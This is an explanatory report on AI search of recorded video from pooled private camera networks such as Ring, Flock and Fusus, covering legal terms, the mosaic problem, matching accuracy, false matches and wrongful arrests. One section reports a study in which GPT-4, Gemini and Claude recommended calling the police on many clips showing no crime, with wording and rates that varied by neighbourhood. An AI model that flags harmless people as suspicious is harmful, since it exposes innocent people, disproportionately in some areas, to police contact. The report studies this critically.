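# AI Search of Recorded Video from Private Camera Networks, and the Mosaic Problem

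## What are pooled private camera networks, and who can search them?

A pooled private camera network is a set of cameras that households, businesses or associations own, with recordings that other people can search or request through one shared system. Most such networks began as ordinary purchases, such as a household's video doorbell to catch parcel thieves, a shop's car park camera, or a plate reader at a homeowners association's gate. A plate reader photographs passing vehicles and records the plate, time and place in a searchable database. According to Parks Associates' *Cameras at the Crossroads*, roughly 33 million US homes, 27 percent of those with an internet connection, have a video doorbell. The recordings often go to a company's servers, where software can search them for a particular object. Searching stored recordings after the event is called retrospective search, as opposed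 to live monitoring.

### A search for a lost dog

Ring, a maker of doorbell and security cameras that Amazon bought in 2018, runs the best-known pooled private camera network. Its Search Party feature, launched in autumn 2025, uses software to search many households' recordings at once for a missing dog. Ring advertised the feature during the Super Bowl in February 2026. In the commercial, Ring's founder Jamie Siminoff says that one posted photo "starts outdoor cameras looking for a match", and a box labelled "Milo Match" appears around a dog on the screen, according to 404 Media's *With Ring, American Consumers Built a Surveillance Dragnet*.

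A search begins when someone writes a lost-dog post in the Ring app and accepts the offer to start a Search Party. That person needs a free account on Neighbors, Ring's local message feed, but doesn't need a Ring camera or subscription. The search can cover only the area around the pet owner's home, and neighbours can see the post. Ring's *Be a hero in your neighborhood* presents the limited area and the visible post as protections against misuse.

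Software then checks the saved video of nearby outdoor cameras for a dog like the one in the post. It doesn't search indoor cameras, or cameras without a paid subscription, because Ring has no saved video from the latter. If the software finds a possible match, the camera's owner receives an alert with a picture of the missing dog and the clip from their own camera. According to Ring's *Keeping your community safe with Search Party*, the camera's owner may ignore the alert or respond to it. If they share the clip, it appears as a comment under the original post. The search ends after a few hours unless the pet owner confirms that the dog is still missing.

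The camera's owner therefore has a say over sharing footage, but only after it has been scanned. Search Party is on by default, and Consumer Reports' *Ring Privacy and Security Settings You Should Check Right Now* notes that a new report sets off a scan of every available Ring camera in the neighbourhood without a fresh request for permission. An owner who objects has to switch the setting off in the app, for all cameras or one by one. Other household members with shared access receive the alerts but cannot change the setting.

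Raja Krishnamoorthi (2026), a Democratic congressman from Illinois, counted six steps to disable the feature and described the owner's consent as merely passive. His letter to Ring also raised the situation of people the cameras record, including those near hospitals, clinics, schools and courthouses. Passers-by have no setting to change, though a dog search affects them little because the software discards everything that is not a dog. If the target were something else, it would matter more that scanning comes before sharing, because even a search that ends with no shared clips has gone through every participating household's recordings.

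Ring already uses the system for a second purpose, detecting wildfires. When Watch Duty, a non-profit that tracks wildfires, reports one, eligible cameras nearby start checking for flames and smoke, again by default. Owners can then choose to send Watch Duty still images with the camera's location, and Watch Duty may put the images on its public map.

In an October 2025 email to staff, which 404 Media obtained and published in February 2026, Siminoff wrote that the foundation built with Search Party, "first for finding dogs", would become one of the most important technologies for Ring's mission. He said staff could now see a future "where we are able to zero out crime in neighborhoods". Engadget's *Ring could be planning to expand Search Party feature beyond dogs* quotes the email but cautions that it does not necessarily amount to a company plan. In March 2026, Siminoff argued publicly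 that police would have "solved" the disappearance of Nancy Guthrie in Arizona if more people had cameras on their homes (Gioino and Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Ring CEO Jamie Siminoff believes if people had more cameras*).

Engadget also quotes Ring's reply that the tool "does not process human biometrics or track people". The company added that owners had always decided whether to hand over a clip. Android Authority's *Ring pushes back after 'zero out crime' email sparks privacy fears* (2026) quotes a longer statement, in which Ring said that Siminoff had meant the long-term potential of many customer-controlled features working together, and that it had designed no single feature to "zero out crime".

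The reply and the email are compatible. Ring described what Search Party does now, and Siminoff described what might later be built on the same foundation. Getting from one to the other seems to require little engineering, because Ring already sells the other parts. An owner can type "person with a package" into a search box and get matching clips from their own cameras, according to Ring's *Getting started with Community Requests*. Familiar Faces uses face recognition to tag people the owner knows, according to Biometric Update's *Ring expands ‘Search Party’ function from lost dogs to broader surveillance*. Those tools look for people within one customer's cameras, while Search Party looks for dogs and fires across households. Combining the two abilities would be mostly a product decision. Ring has announced no such decision, and its February 2026 statements deny that Search Party has this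 combined ability.

### Four forms of pooling

Ring uses a maker's cloud, in which the household owns the camera and the maker stores the video on its own servers. Ring keeps a subscriber's recordings for 180 days unless the owner picks a shorter period, which can be as short as one day. Owners can search their own clips, and Ring's software can process clips across many owners for a feature such as Search Party, but the police can do neither. Ring states that local police cannot view live feeds or control its devices. Google's Nest cameras follow the same pattern, with storage times that depend on the customer's plan. Police who want video from a maker's archive have to go through the company, so its disclosure policies matter in practice, including where the law lets it choose whether to disclose.

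A police video hub takes the company out of that position. The leading product, Fusus, belongs to Axon, the maker of Taser weapons and police body cameras. It puts cameras from many owners on one map in a police control room. A business or household can take part through registration or integration, which public discussion often confuses. Owners who register a camera only tell the police that it exists and where it is, so officers know where to ask for footage. With integration, the owner connects the camera to Fusus, usually through a small device on the owner's network, and officers can open the feed from their own screens. The owner keeps the camera and can set conditions, such as letting officers connect only after someone presses a panic button. How far back officers can look depends on the owner's recorder and the local agreement, so Fusus has no single retention period.

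Flock Safety, a vendor founded in 2017, stores and pools records from the roadside cameras it leases to customers. The cameras photograph every passing vehicle. Because they are leased, a homeowners association often does not own the camera at its gate, though Flock says the customer owns the data. Homeowners associations were Flock's first customers and still made up more than 40 percent of its business four years in, before police contracts came to dominate, according to *Meet Flock, the $8 billion startup backed by a16z and Tiger* (Gioino, 2026). Police can search the records by plate or by a description, such as a colour or a bumper sticker, and can search across thousands of jurisdictions at once where customers have agreed to share.

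Flock's standard retention period has been 30 days. In August 2026 the company recommended a new default of seven days, with an "Evidence Mode" that lets detectives keep particular records longer. ACLU's *Despite New Updates, Flock’s Creepy Cameras Remain Major Civil Liberties Threat* quotes Flock's reasoning that about 90 percent of searches already fall within a week of the data's collection. Each customer still sets its own period by contract, and these periods vary widely. Gioino reports that the inspector general of the Los Angeles Police Department found one agreement under which Flock keeps all collected data for five years. Sharing weakens a local limit further, because a city that deletes its data after a week does not control copies that another agency made before then.

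In October 2025, Flock and Ring announced that police could use Flock's software to send Ring owners footage requests, which ask camera owners in an area to hand over recordings voluntarily. The companies cancelled the plan in February 2026, days after the Super Bowl commercial, saying the work would take more time and resources than they had expected. The link never went live, and no Ring footage reached Flock through it.

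In New Orleans, the non-profit Project NOLA pools video from cameras on homes, shops, churches and other private property. The hosts provide the site and the connection, and the video streams to Project NOLA's control room. Its staff search the recordings, which go back about 30 days, and pass what they find to the police, so the police don't need their own search accounts. The staff also decide what to look for, whereas an officer or a camera owner decides in the other arrangements. Their use of face recognition has made the network controversial.

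### How large the networks are

Flock's size is the best documented. The company told Axios that it has more than 120,000 cameras across the country (*Behind the massive blowback against Flock cameras*, 2026). That figure can be checked independently because a security researcher, Joshua Michael, found an access token on Flock's servers that required no login and used it to download the company's device records in December 2025. DeFlock The USA's *Flock’s Camera Count Was Roughly Right* (2026) counted 123,638 plate readers in service in those records. Volunteers who log cameras they spot on the street had separately recorded 115,062. DeFlock The USA campaigns against these cameras and had reason to prefer a bigger number, but it rejected the popular claim that Flock runs twice as many as it admits. That claim came from counting all 183,858 plate-reader entries in the file, including 41,281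 cameras still in planning and 18,939 that Flock had already retired.

The same records show that Flock has expanded well beyond license plate readers. They list 13,231 Condor video cameras, 15,807 acoustic sensors, and 34,031 entries for Wing, a product line that connects video cameras customers already have. Of these products, Wing most resembles a police hub. The totals don't separate associations' and businesses' cameras from those that police departments lease, so the private share of the network remains unclear.

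Counts of the police agencies using Flock differ. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, gives 7,000 out of more than 17,000 in the country. *Flock Safety*, a short company profile on the Governors Highway Safety Association's site, lists 5,000 agencies, along with 6,000 communities and 1,000 businesses. The two figures may date from different points in the company's growth. By either count, more than a quarter of US police agencies are customers.

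Ring's numbers are less certain. Siminoff said at a trade show in January 2026 that the company had passed 100 million cameras worldwide, according to TBPN Digest's *Ring founder Jamie Siminoff* (2026), which is a weak source because it summarizes an interview. Krishnamoorthi's letter cites a 2023 news story's estimate that about 10 million Americans have Ring doorbells. Neither figure shows how many outdoor cameras in the United States have a subscription and therefore an archive, which is the number that matters for search. The count of partner agencies is more certain. Consumer Reports lists more than 2,600 police departments as Ring partners, with over 620 fire departments and 120 other local agencies.

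### The legal terms

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from conducting unreasonable searches. Courts define "search" more narrowly than everyday speech does, as a government act that intrudes on a person's property or on a reasonable expectation of privacy, meaning one that the person really holds and that society accepts as reasonable. A search normally requires a warrant, which a judge issues only on probable cause. This requires facts that make it fairly likely that evidence of a crime will turn up in the place or records to be searched. The warrant must also specify what officers may look for.

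A subpoena is a weaker legal tool. It is a binding demand for information, but Ring's *Law Enforcement Information Requests in 2020* (2021) explains that subpoenas are usually issued without substantive review by a judge.

An officer who types a description into a system and receives clips from two hundred cameras has searched in the ordinary sense, but may or may not have carried out a search under the Fourth Amendment. If not, the amendment requires neither a warrant nor probable cause.

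### How police obtain footage

Police can ask camera owners for video. Ring's current tool for this, Community Requests, succeeds earlier police programmes that drew heavy criticism. A local police or fire agency posts a request with a description of the incident, the time window, a map of the area and an investigator's contact details. Ring owners in that area get a notification and an email. Owners who want to help can choose clips and send them to Axon Evidence, a storage system the agency controls. The agency does not learn who saw the request or who declined.

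Owners choose whether to share a clip, but their consent covers more than they might expect. The investigator automatically receives the owner's home address and email address along with the clip. Once it is shared, the owner cannot take it back or have it deleted. Justin Brookman, who directs technology policy at Consumer Reports, warns that owners have no control over how long the police keep a video or what they do with it. No one asks the people who appear in the video for their consent.

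If the owner refuses, or if the police would rather not alert the owner, the police can serve a legal order on the company. Ring's *Law Enforcement Legal Process Guidelines* allow the company to release account information, such as names, addresses and billing details, in response to a valid subpoena or warrant. Videos count as content, which Ring does not release on a subpoena alone. Ring also says that it objects to orders it considers too broad, such as a subpoena for the location of every Ring device in a city. It notifies the account owner before it discloses anything, unless the law forbids this or Ring has a clear indication of illegal conduct involving its products.

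A company can hand over only what it holds and can read. Ring has no video from customers without a subscription, and none after the retention period the customer chose. A new default encryption, which Ring began to introduce in 2026, will further limit what it can hand over, because the company deletes its copy of the keys after 24 hours. The police can still direct an order to the camera's owner.

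In an emergency, the company may disclose video without the owner's consent or a court order. Ring reserves this for cases of imminent danger of death or serious physical injury, decides for itself whether a request qualifies, and normally tells the owner afterwards. In a July 2022 letter, Amazon said it had made 11 such disclosures so far that year, the first time it had published a figure, according to Fortune's *Amazon handed Ring footage to police without user consent* (2022). Google also gives police Nest footage in emergencies without a warrant, according to a Verge story reposted by TechYes. Amazon's 11 disclosures are few compared with the millions of cameras in use, but the figure covers only half a year and predates current search tools.

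Direct access through a hub or a vendor's search page lets officers search without an owner reading each request or a company lawyer reviewing an order. A shopkeeper who connects a camera to Fusus, or an association that shares its Flock data with the police, agrees once, in advance, to future searches. After that, the limits on an officer's search come from the agreement, the department's policy and the software's settings, which may require a case number or a typed reason.

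### The mosaic problem

A viewer learns almost nothing about a woman from one doorbell clip of her walking past a house. The owner may lawfully film the pavement and give the clip to the police, and an officer may lawfully watch it. The same is true of each of a hundred clips from across town. Put in order, those clips can show where she lives, which clinic she visits, where she prays and which protest she joined. This is the mosaic problem, in which many observations that each reveal little together reveal a person's private life, yet none of them breaks rules that judge each observation separately.

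A murder inquiry shows how this joining works. After a gunman killed two people at Brown University in December 2025, the Providence police had a tip about a grey Nissan with Florida plates. According to Gioino, they searched 30 days of history from more than 70 Flock cameras for that description and found that the car had passed 14 times since the start of the month. The search gave them the plate number, which led to a rental record and then to the suspect. Few people would object to that use, but the cameras had photographed every other car on those streets in the same way, and the same query would work on any of them. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Gioino that plate-reader systems have become so common that they can "reconstruct your entire daily life".

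## How does AI search recorded video, and how often is it wrong?

Software can search a month of video from hundreds of cameras in seconds because it processes the video in advance. As each recording arrives, the software reduces the images to lists of numbers, labels them with the camera and time, and stores them. A later search compares these numbers, so nobody needs the video until someone opens a clip. Mistakes can enter at every stage. The most serious for an innocent person is a false match, a search result that shows someone or something other than the target.

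### From recording to result

A detection model first draws a box around each person, vehicle or animal in a frame. Someone who walks past a camera appears in dozens of frames, so tracking software joins the boxes that seem to show the same person into one track. Each track counts as one sighting, which is one person passing one camera once. If two people cross in front of the lens, the software may swap them, leaving a track that mixes the two.

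Another model turns the pictures into embeddings, which are lists of numbers computed so that similar things get similar numbers. Many products use CLIP, which OpenAI trained on pictures paired with captions and published in 2021. Because of this training, the phrase "red jacket, grey backpack" and a picture of a person dressed that way get similar embeddings, even if nobody has labelled the picture.

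Products differ in what they embed. Verkada, which sells cameras to businesses and institutions, crops each detected person or vehicle out of the frame and embeds the crop, according to its *Scaling Natural-Language Video Search*. Ring takes frames at regular intervals and embeds each one as a list of 768 numbers, according to *Ring’s Billion-Scale Semantic Video Search with Amazon RDS for PostgreSQL and pgvector*, from Amazon's cloud division, AWS. Embedding a whole frame suits a search for "package delivery" but probably works less well for one person's clothing, since the person may fill only a small part of the picture. AWS gives "someone wearing a blue shirt" as a typical query, but Ring's *Getting started with Video Search* warns that searches for "specific people or characteristics" may return nothing.

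The database stores each embedding with the camera and the time. Ring holds 100 to 200 billion embeddings and adds about two billion a day. It keeps each user's embeddings in a separate partition of about one gigabyte and scans only that partition when the user types a search, which makes searches faster. The same model produces the embeddings for every household, so the one-household limit on Ring's text search comes from how the company arranged its database.

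The software turns the query, whether a typed phrase or a photo of a person, into an embedding using the same model it uses for the pictures. Searching for a face requires a separate model trained on faces. License plates are simpler to search because the software has already read the characters and can compare them as text.

The software then scores every stored embedding by its similarity to the query. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of numbers, where q is the query and v a stored embedding:

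cos(q, v) = (q · v) / (‖q‖ × ‖v‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results. The bottom divides by the lengths of the two lists, so that only their direction counts. For example, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) have a cosine of 0.96, which means they are nearly identical, while (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6) have a cosine of 0, which means they have no similarity. Ring scales all its embeddings to length one beforehand, so the top of the fraction alone gives the same answer.

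Ring compares the query with every embedding in the partition, whereas many databases use a shortcut that skips some. AWS says Ring's full comparison gives "100% recall", but that figure measures only whether the search finds the embeddings closest to the query. If an embedding represents a dark or blurred scene badly, the clip still ranks low in the results and the user may never see it.

Every stored embedding gets a score, so a ranked list has a top result even when the target never passed a camera. Systems can deal with this by dropping results below a threshold score. Raising the threshold lets in fewer false matches but misses more true sightings. *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching* (2026) notes that the best threshold for faces depends on the software, the conditions and the people in the database, so each deployment has to work out its own.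 This is harder for a pooled network, where cameras on porches and in car parks differ in height, lens and lighting.

Software or an investigator can then link the hits from different cameras into a route. One simple check is to divide the distance between two cameras by the time between their hits. If the resulting speed is impossible, at least one hit is wrong. In San Diego, police jailed a man named Parra for nearly a month over an attempted carjacking after a Flock camera flagged his car. According to *When Flock Cameras Become Judge and Jury* (2026), published by the campaign site Ban the Cams, the camera had recorded the car five miles away, 23 seconds after the crime. The car would have had to average about 780 miles per hour to cover that distance. The software had matched the car's make, model and visual features, and the police did not check the time.

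### Faces, clothes, descriptions and plates

Four methods can pick out a person or their car in stored video. Face recognition compares faces. Re-identification matches a person across cameras by overall appearance, such as clothing and build, without needing the face. Attribute search looks for anyone who fits a description. Plate reading identifies a vehicle, which may help identify the driver.

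| Method | What it needs | What defeats it | How long it can link sightings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | A close, clear view of the face and a reference photo | Distance, masks, steep angles, poor light | Years |
| Re-identification | A usable view of the body at each camera | A change of clothes, similar outfits, blur | Usually hours |
| Attribute search | A distinctive description | Common clothing, vague wording, darkness | As long as the description fits |
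| Plate reading | A legible plate | Misread characters, swapped plates, a different driver | As long as the car keeps its plate |

Home cameras recognize faces only at short range. Ring's *Familiar Faces* gives a limit of 9 to 13 feet for sharper cameras and about 6 feet for older 1080p models. Ring recommends mounting a doorbell four feet off the ground, because a higher camera recognizes people only when they come closer. Recognition works best when someone walks straight towards the camera in daylight, and worse when they cross its view. *AI Feature*, a help page from Blink, another Amazon camera brand, puts the best range at 0.5 to 3 metres. A visitor at the door meets these conditions, but someone walking along the pavement usually doesn't. Police can still export a clip of that person and run a still from it through their own face recognition system, whatever the picture quality.

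Google's *Learn about familiar face detection* says that the company's cameras use body size, clothing colour and other signals to recognise people when a face is not visible. Hall (2026) reported this change in June in *Google Home cameras will soon recognise you through your fashion sense*. Nest cameras in the same home share one library of faces, so if one camera identifies a visitor at the front door, another can apply the same name to someone in the same coat who is facing away. This is re-identification within a single home. A 9to5Google writer who uses a Nest camera every day said that the face feature "just doesn't work very well", but that the clothing update sounded promising.

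Attribute search finds people by description, so the person doesn't have to be known. Flock's version, FreeForm, accepts phrases such as "man in blue shirt and cowboy hat", and Flock Safety's *Flock FreeForm* says it works without face recognition. Officers can also ask for an alert when a new match appears. Searches for people need full video cameras, as TechRadar's *Flock's AI search tool for police officers has been reverse engineered* points out, so most of Flock's plate readers can't be used for them. Police have still run at least hundreds of these searches. 404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars* lists "heavy-set male with a black and white hat" and "person on skateboard" among the queries, and reports that some mention the target's race.

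The software treats everyone who fits the search phrase as a correct result. *Open-Attribute Person Retrieval* (2025) notes that many pedestrians fit a common description, so a rare feature narrows a search much more. Flock's page quotes a police operator in Elk Grove, California, who used to look through as many as 6,000 hits for one car and now gets three. The shorter list saves a great deal of time if it includes the right car, but if it doesn't, the operator has less reason to keep looking.

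For the mosaic problem, what matters most is how far apart in time a method can link sightings. Clothing can link a woman's walk to a clinic with her walk home that afternoon, but it is much less useful for linking sightings several days apart. A license plate can link sightings months apart, as far back as the records go. Methods can also be combined. For example, if face recognition identifies someone at one door, a search for their coat can find them in that day's video from twenty other cameras.

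### How accurate the methods are

Researchers test re-identification by giving the software a picture of a person and having it search for the same person in a gallery of pictures from other cameras. Rank-1 accuracy is the share of queries for which the top result is correct. Mean average precision, or mAP, also measures how well the software finds the person's other pictures. For each correct picture, researchers calculate the share of results up to and including it that are correct, then average these shares to get the query's average precision. If the gallery has two pictures of the person and they come first and fourth in the results, the shares are 1/1 and 2/4, and the average precision is 75 percent. The mAP is the mean of the average precision over all queries.

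*Thinking Before Matching* (2026) tested one system on several datasets, some in which people wear the same clothes on every camera and some in which they change. *QA-ReID* (2026) tested another system on people who had changed clothes. The figures below for the second system come from a version without its last two components, so the full version may do better.

| Dataset | Clothing | Rank-1 | mAP | Source |
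|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market1501 | Same | 96.5% | 92.5% | *Thinking Before Matching* |
| CUHK03 | Same | 87.7% | 85.6% | *Thinking Before Matching* |
| MSMT17 | Same | 86.8% | – | *Thinking Before Matching* |
| VC-Clothes | Changed | 90.2% | – | *Thinking Before Matching* |
| PRCC | Changed | – | 46.2% | *Thinking Before Matching* |
| PRCC | Changed | 58.2% | 55.3% | *QA-ReID* |
| LTCC | Changed | 37.5% | 18.2% | *QA-ReID* |

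When people change clothes, scores on real pictures fall by roughly half. Scores fall less on the VC-Clothes dataset, but *Two-Stage Prompt Learning* (2026) explains that its pictures come from the video game Grand Theft Auto V. The LTCC dataset is harder and more lifelike, with 152 real people who each appear in two to fourteen outfits. On LTCC, the top result was wrong more often than right.

Poor pictures lower accuracy further. Systems that recognize people who have changed clothes often rely on body shape, and *SAS-VPReID* (2026) warns that they may fail when people are far away and look small and blurred. Under severe changes of light, a comparison system in *Thinking Before Matching* ranked a different person on a bicycle first because the dark silhouettes overlapped. A pooled network of doorbell cameras combines these problems, with wide lenses, odd angles, night recordings and people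 at the far edge of the picture.

The test galleries are also small. DeepChange, one of the more realistic datasets, has pictures of 1,121 people from 17 outdoor cameras in a real surveillance system. *Heterogeneous Vision-Language Ensemble with Disagreement-Aware Reranking for Text-Based Person Anomaly Retrieval* (2026) describes a 2026 contest in text-based person search that gave systems 1,978 written descriptions and 36,773 pictures to search. Each description had one correct picture, and the remaining 34,795 pictures were distractors. *ICON* (2026) reports how often the right person appears in the top five or ten results as well as at the top, to imitate an operator who checks a short list. These scores measure how well a system ranks a target who is in the gallery, which is an easier test than most police searches.

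*Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025) points out that most academic tests of face recognition assume the wanted person is in the database, but police cannot know whether that is true. If the person is missing, the correct result is no match, and any name the system returns belongs to someone innocent. Government testers in the United States therefore count both false positives, when the system matches someone who has no picture in the database, and misses, when it fails to return someone who does.

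A larger face database makes false positives more likely because it holds more lookalikes. *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (2025) started with a database of 202 people from IJB-S, a dataset of surveillance video, and added between 1,000 and 10,000 strangers. Accuracy fell steadily as the database grew, and police databases can hold millions of faces.

Jalopnik's *Flock Cameras Are Going To Get Drivers Killed* reports that Flock has claimed 93 to 99 percent accuracy in reading plates, and calculates that even 99 percent accuracy would leave 200 million errors among the 20 billion plates read each month. Most of these errors do no harm, because a misread plate triggers an alert only if the wrong characters happen to match a plate on a police list. But errors matter in retrospective search, where a misread can omit a car from the record of a place it visited or wrongly add another car.

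### Why a wide search returns mostly false matches

A small error rate can produce many false matches in a large search. For example, a network of 2,000 cameras that each record 300 sightings of people a day, with 30 days of storage, would hold 18 million sightings (2,000 × 300 × 30). If the software wrongly matched one sighting in 100,000 to the person in the query, a search of the whole archive would return 180 false matches.

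Suppose also that the target passed the cameras 50 times and that the software finds 80 percent of those sightings, which makes 40. The investigator receives 220 hits, of which 40 are right, or about 18 percent. In general:

share of hits that are right = (r × T) / (r × T + f × N)

Here T is the number of times the target appears, r is the share of those appearances that the software finds, N is the number of sightings searched, and f is the false-match rate. For half the hits in this example to be right, the false-match rate would have to fall to about one in 450,000. If the target never passed a camera, all 180 hits would be wrong, but the list would look much the same.

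If the search is limited to 20 cameras and two hours, the software goes through about 500 sightings and returns 0.005 false hits on average, or one in every 200 such searches. If the target passed once, a hit is more than 99 percent likely to be right. A hit is more reliable here than in the wider search only because the same software compared the target with fewer innocent people.

In practice, false matches cluster on certain people, which the simple calculation leaves out. The 18 million sightings may come from a few hundred thousand people, many of whom pass the same cameras every day. A man who resembles the target and lives nearby could account for dozens of the false hits. His sightings would form a plausible route with feasible travel times because they all show the same person. A travel-time check would not expose the error, and an investigator could easily read the consistent pattern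 as confirmation.

Searching by description makes the numbers worse. If one sighting in 1,000 shows a red jacket and a grey backpack, the full archive contains 18,000 such sightings, all of which correctly match the query. The two-hour search would contain an average of one for every two searches. Police can run a search that narrow only when they already know roughly where and when to look, as they do after a robbery. They can't when they want to know everywhere a person has been, so the searches that reveal the most about a private life also produce the most errors.

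### What a human check catches and misses

Police departments commonly treat a match as a lead that an officer must check. The officer can rule out many false matches by sight, such as a child when the target is an adult, or a car with the wrong number of doors. The officer can also compare a match with phone records, receipts or an alibi. Checking by sight works less well for faces, because the reviewer has to choose among the people the software picked out as looking most like the target.

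Several people had the chance to catch the error in the case of Robert Dillon, a crabber from Fort Myers, Florida. A man had tried to lure a 12-year-old girl at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, more than 300 miles from Dillon's home. An employee of the Jacksonville sheriff's office ran grainy surveillance pictures through a face recognition system, which returned Dillon as a 93 percent match, according to Biometric Update's *Florida man's facial recognition match not probable cause for wrongful arrest*. Such a score normally measures how similar two pictures are, not the chance that they show the same person.

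A restaurant employee then picked Dillon's photo out of a line-up, but this wasn't independent evidence. ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) explains that a false match usually resembles the suspect, so a witness will tend to choose it over random filler photos. The police got a warrant and arrested Dillon in August 2024. Prosecutors later dropped the charges.

The ACLU represents Dillon in a lawsuit filed in June 2026, so its account gives his side. It says the police left important facts out of the warrant application. An employee had called the suspect a "regular" at the restaurant, Dillon had told the police that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach, and a plate reader search had found no trace of his car near the restaurant around the time of the crime. The lack of a plate record would not have cleared him by itself, since he could have come in another car,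 but together these facts gave the police good reason to doubt the match.

New York police jailed Trevis Williams for more than two days in 2025 after a face match from blurry CCTV. ZME Science's *NYC man was jailed for days because of a blurry CCTV image* reports that Williams is 1.88 metres tall and weighs about 104 kilograms, while the victim had described a man about 20 centimetres shorter and 30 kilograms lighter. Payne (2026), in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, links a wrongful arrest by Jacksonville officers to poor use of face recognition and a lack of "investigative rigor".

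The ACLU knows of 15 people in the United States whom police wrongfully arrested after a false face match. The true number could be higher, because a case becomes known only if someone discloses the search. These cases also don't give an error rate, because nobody has published how many face searches police run or how many lead to the right person.

Plate reader matches are easier to check because an officer can often read the plate on the car ahead, but officers don't always do so. According to a lawsuit that CBS News describes, a camera in Española, New Mexico, misread the last digit of a plate, a 2, as a 7, and police handcuffed the driver's 12-year-old sister. CBS found that such mistakes often combine machine and human error. People also enter wrong information into the system. The Institute for Justice (2026), a legal group that opposes this surveillance, lists a Colorado driver whom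 police stopped repeatedly because officers had mistakenly put his plate number on an alert list.

In a rare count from inside a department, a Los Angeles police audit found that officers had improperly investigated 161 people in two months after plate readers flagged their cars as stolen, according to 404 Media's *LAPD Regularly Pulled Over Innocent People*. The department let its Flock contract expire partly for this reason. These cases come from live alerts, where an officer may have seconds to decide. A detective searching old recordings has time to check, though the Dillon case suggests time alone is not enough to prevent mistakes.

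### When a model judges what a clip shows

Some products now describe events as well as find them. Ring can add names from Familiar Faces to its written descriptions of clips, and Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home camera features* lists AI descriptions, a daily summary and a way to search the video history in ordinary language. Even if the software finds the right clip and person, its description can wrongly make harmless behaviour sound suspicious.

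Jain, Calacci and Wilson (2024), in *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"*, tested GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 and Claude 3 Sonnet on 928 Ring videos. Owners had posted the clips on Ring's Neighbors app in 2019, in the areas around Los Angeles, San Francisco and New York. Each clip showed one person and lasted less than a minute. Paid annotators labelled 39 percent of the clips as showing a theft or break-in. The researchers gave each model up to ten frames from each clip and asked whether a crime was happening and, in a separate prompt, whether someone should call the police. They asked each question three times per clip.

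The models rarely identified a crime but often recommended calling the police. Gemini never answered yes to the crime question, GPT-4 did in about 0.5 percent of its answers, and Claude did in about 12 percent. Yet Gemini and Claude advised calling the police in about 45 percent of cases, and GPT-4 did in 20 percent of the cases it answered. When the annotators had seen no crime, the rates were still 38.5 percent for Gemini, 43 percent for Claude and 11.9 percent for GPT-4. The GPT-4 figures are less reliable because it refused to answer the police question about four times out of five.

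The models' recommendations differed by neighbourhood, but not always in the same direction. For clips that showed a crime, Gemini advised calling the police more often in majority-white areas (64.7 percent) than in majority-minority ones (51.8 percent), and Claude showed a smaller gap in the same direction. For clips without a crime, no model's recommendations differed significantly between the two kinds of area. But after the researchers adjusted for the activity, the time of day, the person's appearance and other features of the area, GPT-4 and Gemini were less likely to recommend the police as the share of white residents rose. The models had not received the location. Their wording also differed by area. For example, the phrase "casing the property" was more typical of Gemini's answers for minority areas. All three models were more likely to recommend the police for night-time clips,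 but none was more likely to do so when the person had darker skin.

The companies have since replaced all three models several times, so these percentages are a poor guide to current products. The sample also contained far more crime than a doorbell normally records. When crime is rarer, any model that sometimes flags harmless clips will raise more false alarms per crime. If one clip in 1,000 showed a crime, a model that flagged 38.5 percent of harmless clips would raise about 385 false alarms for every crime recorded.

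In *Designing Multi-Robot Ground Video Sensemaking with Public Safety Professionals* (2026), Zhou, Park and colleagues worked with six police agencies on a tool that finds incidents in patrol robots' video and lets officers search it by description. They tested it on 20 staged recordings, half made by day and half at night. On a combined measure of false alarms and missed events, it scored 6 percent better than Google's Gemini 2.0 in daylight and 23 percent better at night, which suggests that Gemini had more trouble in the dark. The nine professionals who tried the tool said it saved work, though they worried about false alarms. They also said the model's written explanations made them more confident, which helps only when the explanations are right. The study did not test whether the model treats neighbourhoods differently.

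## How does searching the past change what police can do?

A searchable archive of video changes police work in four ways. Finding out where someone has been costs far less. Police no longer have to choose a target before the recording starts. They can start with a place or a description and search for people who match it. And as software improves, they can use old recordings in new ways. It helps to consider these effects separately, because an argument that addresses one often doesn't apply to the others.

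### What it costs to follow someone

*Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (Bankston and Soltani, 2014) estimates what US federal agents would spend to track one suspect around the clock. An FBI agent of average experience cost about $130,962 a year with benefits, or $50 an hour over 2,600 working hours. One agent following on foot costs $50 an hour, but the suspect may notice or slip away. Following covertly by car takes five cars, so that one can follow whichever way the suspect turns. With one agent in each car and running costs of $5 an hour per car, this comes to $275 an hour.

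A radio beeper hidden in the suspect's car reduces the team to two agents in one vehicle, who follow the signal from a few miles away. With a GPS tracker, no one has to follow the car. Two agents spend an hour installing the tracker and an hour removing it, and the tracking service charges $40 a month. Phone companies can supply a phone's location without agents installing a device, for fees that varied widely between companies in 2009.

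| Method | Cost per hour over one day | Cost per hour over 28 days | Total for 28 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert tail with five cars | $275 | $275 | $184,800 |
| Radio beeper | $113 | $105 | $70,760 |
| GPS tracker | $10 | $0.36 | $240 |
| Location from the phone company | $1.25 to $5.21 | $0.04 to $4.17 | $30 to $2,800 |

Tailing someone with five cars for 28 days costs 770 times as much as tracking them by GPS. These estimates leave out equipment and the time spent reviewing the results, which is modest for GPS but the main expense for video.

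Suppose that 2,000 cameras record continuously for 30 days, producing 1.44 million hours of video (2,000 × 24 × 30). Paying people $30 an hour to watch it all once would cost $43.2 million and occupy about 550 of them for a year. An indexed search of the same archive takes seconds. An officer still has to check the hits, but checking the 220 hits in the earlier example, most of them false, would take less than four hours at a minute each and cost $110 at the same wage.

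The $43.2 million is a high estimate, since many doorbells record only when something moves and a viewer can skip through empty scenes. But even a 99 percent reduction would leave a bill of $432,000, which few investigations could justify. Camera owners and police departments pay for the index in advance through subscriptions and contracts, so one more search costs almost nothing extra.

The saving matters much less for a narrow search. Twenty cameras over two hours produce 40 hours of video. Paying someone to watch it all would cost $1,200, which detectives could always afford for a serious crime, but they could not search a whole city's cameras for a month.

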